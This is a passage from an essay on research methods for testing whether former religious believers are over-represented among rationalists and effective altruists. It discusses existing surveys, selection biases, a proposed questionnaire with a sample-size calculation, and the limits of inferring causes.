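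Older surveys could help. Astral Codex Ten's *2022 ACX Survey Results* (2022), a survey with 7,341 responses, includes questions about religious background, the percentage chance that AI will destroy humanity before 2100, length of readership, commenting and meetups. It has no questions about the respondent's own past belief, the age at which they stopped believing, or charitable giving, despite a section titled "Income and Charity". According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024), about 5,500 of 5,981 respondents agreed to share their answers. The 2024 file probably covers religious background and AI too, since the surveys before and after it did.

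The General Social Survey would allow a similar comparison among ordinary Americans, because it records religion at age sixteen and about 1,500 people answered a question on AI in 2024. But that question was about AI taking over jobs, and people can worry about that without expecting anything like a final judgement.

If people join a group because they worry about AI, finding no difference in worry between former believers and other members would be hard to interpret. Former believers might be twice as likely to become very worried, and so be over-represented, but if only very worried people joined, everyone in the group would be equally worried. AI-safety organisations are close to this case. ACX readers come for articles on psychiatry, politics and much else, so a difference is more likely to show up among them.

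### Staying and taking part

The analysis of LessWrong's 2011 survey described earlier comes closest to a published cross-tabulation on this point. It found no difference in family religion between people with strong and weak ties to the site. This is only weak evidence against the congregation view because the measure of ties left out meetups.

Later surveys add very little. If former believers stay longer, a sample with more returning respondents should contain more of them. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of LessWrong respondents who had taken an earlier survey rose from 31 to 52 per cent, and the share from theist families rose from 60 to 63 per cent, but the second rise is well within sampling error.

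Comparing long-standing members with newcomers can also mislead, because the people who left are missing. Suppose 100 former believers and 100 never-religious people join a group, and each set has 20 keen members and 80 casual ones. Five years later, all the keen members remain, along with 20 of the casual former believers and 60 of the casual never-religious members. In a survey then, half of the remaining former believers would be keen, compared with a quarter of the others. A reader could wrongly conclude that a religious past made people more committed, even though former believers were more likely to quit.

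Rethink Priorities' *Engagement*, part of its analysis of the EA Survey, raises this problem and another, using an imaginary trait called being "jazzy". If the jazz movement depended on volunteers in 2015, people who were jazzy then may have been unusually keen to help others, and many would be highly engaged in EA by 2020. If the movement then started paying people, being jazzy in 2020 might be a weak predictor of engagement in 2025. Similarly, leaving a religion may have taken more nerve in 2006 than it does now, so early and recent leavers may be different kinds of people.

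In the EA Survey, engagement is highest among people who got involved at about 20, an age at which many people also leave a religion. A fair comparison would therefore be between former believers and never-religious members who joined at the same age.

The EA Survey is the obvious source of data on giving, the behaviour most relevant to the carry-over view. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2018 Community Demographics and Characteristics* (2018) counted 1,883 non-religious respondents and 209 Christians, and *EA Survey 2017 Series* (2017) links to anonymised answers from the year before. Anyone could use these data to compare donations by current religion, but the published categories don't separate former believers from the never-religious.

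### Interviews and reporting

No interview study or ethnography of rationalists, effective altruists or AI-safety workers appears to have recorded religious history systematically. The closest work is journalism. For her article in The New Atlantis, Burton followed a few people who had become interested in myth and ritual, so she was more likely to meet a pastor's son, as she did, than a contented atheist from a secular family. Several of Brennan's interviewees said that Yudkowsky's essays supplied the raw material for a cult, because they seem to promise readers a place in a small elite that will shape the future. That promise could attract someone who had lost a religious calling, but equally an ambitious teenager who had never had one.

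Plough's *Simulating Religion* describes a rationalist who became a Christian, and its writer doesn't know of many similar conversions. The writer finds a "hunger for the sacred" in the community's invented rituals. The article also explains what Christians can learn from rationalists, so its writer had some reason to look for that hunger.

A useful interview study would choose members without knowing their religious history and include people who were never religious. An interviewer who asks only former believers what rationalism gave them will hear about replacing God, meaning or friends, but can't tell whether other members would describe the same needs. Interviewers could also ask for old diaries, emails or forum posts, which would help show whether someone felt that something was missing at the time or only recognised it later.

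### The missing study

A survey that could separate the explanations would need more precise questions than the existing ones. For example:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| At age 12, how sure were you that God exists, from 0 to 100? | Separates former believers from people who were only raised religious |
| If you stopped believing, in what year? | Allows the shuffle test |
| In what year did you first read a rationalist or EA site, and first attend an event? | Shows the order of events, and separates readers from people looking for company |
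| How often did your religious group talk about the end of the world? | Tests the link with AI futures directly, without guessing from the denomination |
| How many of your close friends belonged to the group, and how many did you lose? | Measures the loss of a congregation |
| What share of your income did you give away last year? | Tests whether habits of giving carry over |

Never-religious people would answer the same questions wherever they apply. Asking about a specific age should help people remember what they believed, although it won't remove hindsight. The organiser of the LessWrong census has considered changing the family background question to ask about the respondent's childhood, but was inclined to keep the old wording so that results stay comparable between years. The census could instead keep the old question and add a new one, though this would make the form longer.

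The comparison group should consist of atheists and agnostics outside these communities, matched on age, country, education and sex. Age matters because the Survey Center on American Life found that 22 per cent of adults under 30 grew up without a religion, compared with 3 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Researchers should not match on personality or taste for argument, though. If a shared temperament explains the pattern, matching on it would remove the difference between the groups and make a correct explanation look false.

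Finding enough matching people is difficult. Even Pew Research Center's (2025) survey of 36,908 adults must have included only about 4,000 atheists and agnostics. Relatively few of them will be men under 40 with a graduate degree, as many ACX readers are. Researchers could give such people more weight, but results that depend heavily on a few respondents are less precise. They could instead recruit a new sample from the groups the study needs. Religion Unplugged reports that Burge and Djupe did something similar, asking many of the same questions of non-religious Americans and members of the Freedom From Religion Foundation.

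How people hear about the survey matters as much as what it asks. Religion News Service reports that a group of former Mormons whom researchers recruited through social media had been more involved in the church than former Mormons in general, had stayed longer, and were less likely to have joined another religion. Seven in ten had been born to parents married in a Mormon temple. A post asking ex-religious rationalists to describe their past would probably attract people like these and exaggerate how devout ex-religious rationalists used to be.

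Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people to decide whether to take a survey before they learn its subject. Scott Alexander did this in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 395* because he wanted to know how common something was, but expected people who had experienced it to be keener to answer. People could still close the page, but researchers could count how many do so at the first question about religion.

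Surveys should also separate respondents by how they were recruited. The B. H. Roberts Foundation's *2023CFLDS Methodology* describes a survey of 3,865 current and former Mormons recruited through letters to home addresses in heavily Mormon counties, Facebook advertisements and word of mouth. Its organisers regard the word-of-mouth group as non-representative. A survey of rationalists could compare people who replied to a personal invitation with people who followed a public link.

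### How many people it would take

Suppose that 25 per cent of non-believers outside the community were once firm believers and that the figure inside is 30 per cent. The usual aim is to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

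where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance. With shares of 0.25 and 0.30 this gives

7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.21) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,250

The study would therefore need about 1,250 non-believers from the community and 1,250 from outside. About 91 per cent of LessWrong respondents are non-believers, so roughly 1,370 members would have to answer, or about 2,750 if the study used only Americans and half of the respondents lived elsewhere. No LessWrong survey since 2016 has come close to either number, but the ACX surveys have exceeded both.

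The sample size needed depends heavily on the size of the difference. Distinguishing 25 per cent from 35 per cent would take about 330 people in each group, and distinguishing 25 per cent from 27 per cent would take about 7,500 in each. Comparisons within the community, such as whether former believers from end-times churches worry more about AI than other former believers, would need a larger overall sample because each comparison uses only some of the members.

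### Association and cause

Even a perfect survey of this kind would show only a correlation between being a former believer and being a member. A gay teenager, for example, may have good reason both to leave a conservative church and to look for an accepting group of outsiders online. The forum reader who remarked on strict religious households, in a comment on the short story *Communities of Rigor*, added that lots of rationalists are queer or transgender, and about a quarter of respondents to LessWrong's 2023 survey were not heterosexual. If many members had this history, former believers would be over-represented even if nobody joined because of anything religion had given them or taken away. Researchers could compare people of the same sexual orientation, but they can't control for causes they haven't thought of or can't measure, and temperament is hard to measure in retrospect.

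Following people from adolescence would at least establish what came first, but very few people become rationalists. If one non-believer in 1,000 became a rationalist within ten years, a study that followed 10,000 non-believers for that long would end with about ten rationalists.

A cheaper approach would be to experiment with invitations. Organisers could invite non-believers to the same meetup with one of four messages, emphasising the future of AI, effective giving, good company or lively argument. If the messages were assigned at random, and the one about company worked much better than the others on former believers but not on never-religious people, that would be good evidence that company is part of what attracts former believers. It would not prove that losing a congregation made them want company, since some may always have been sociable and enjoyed church for the same reason they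 later enjoyed meetups.
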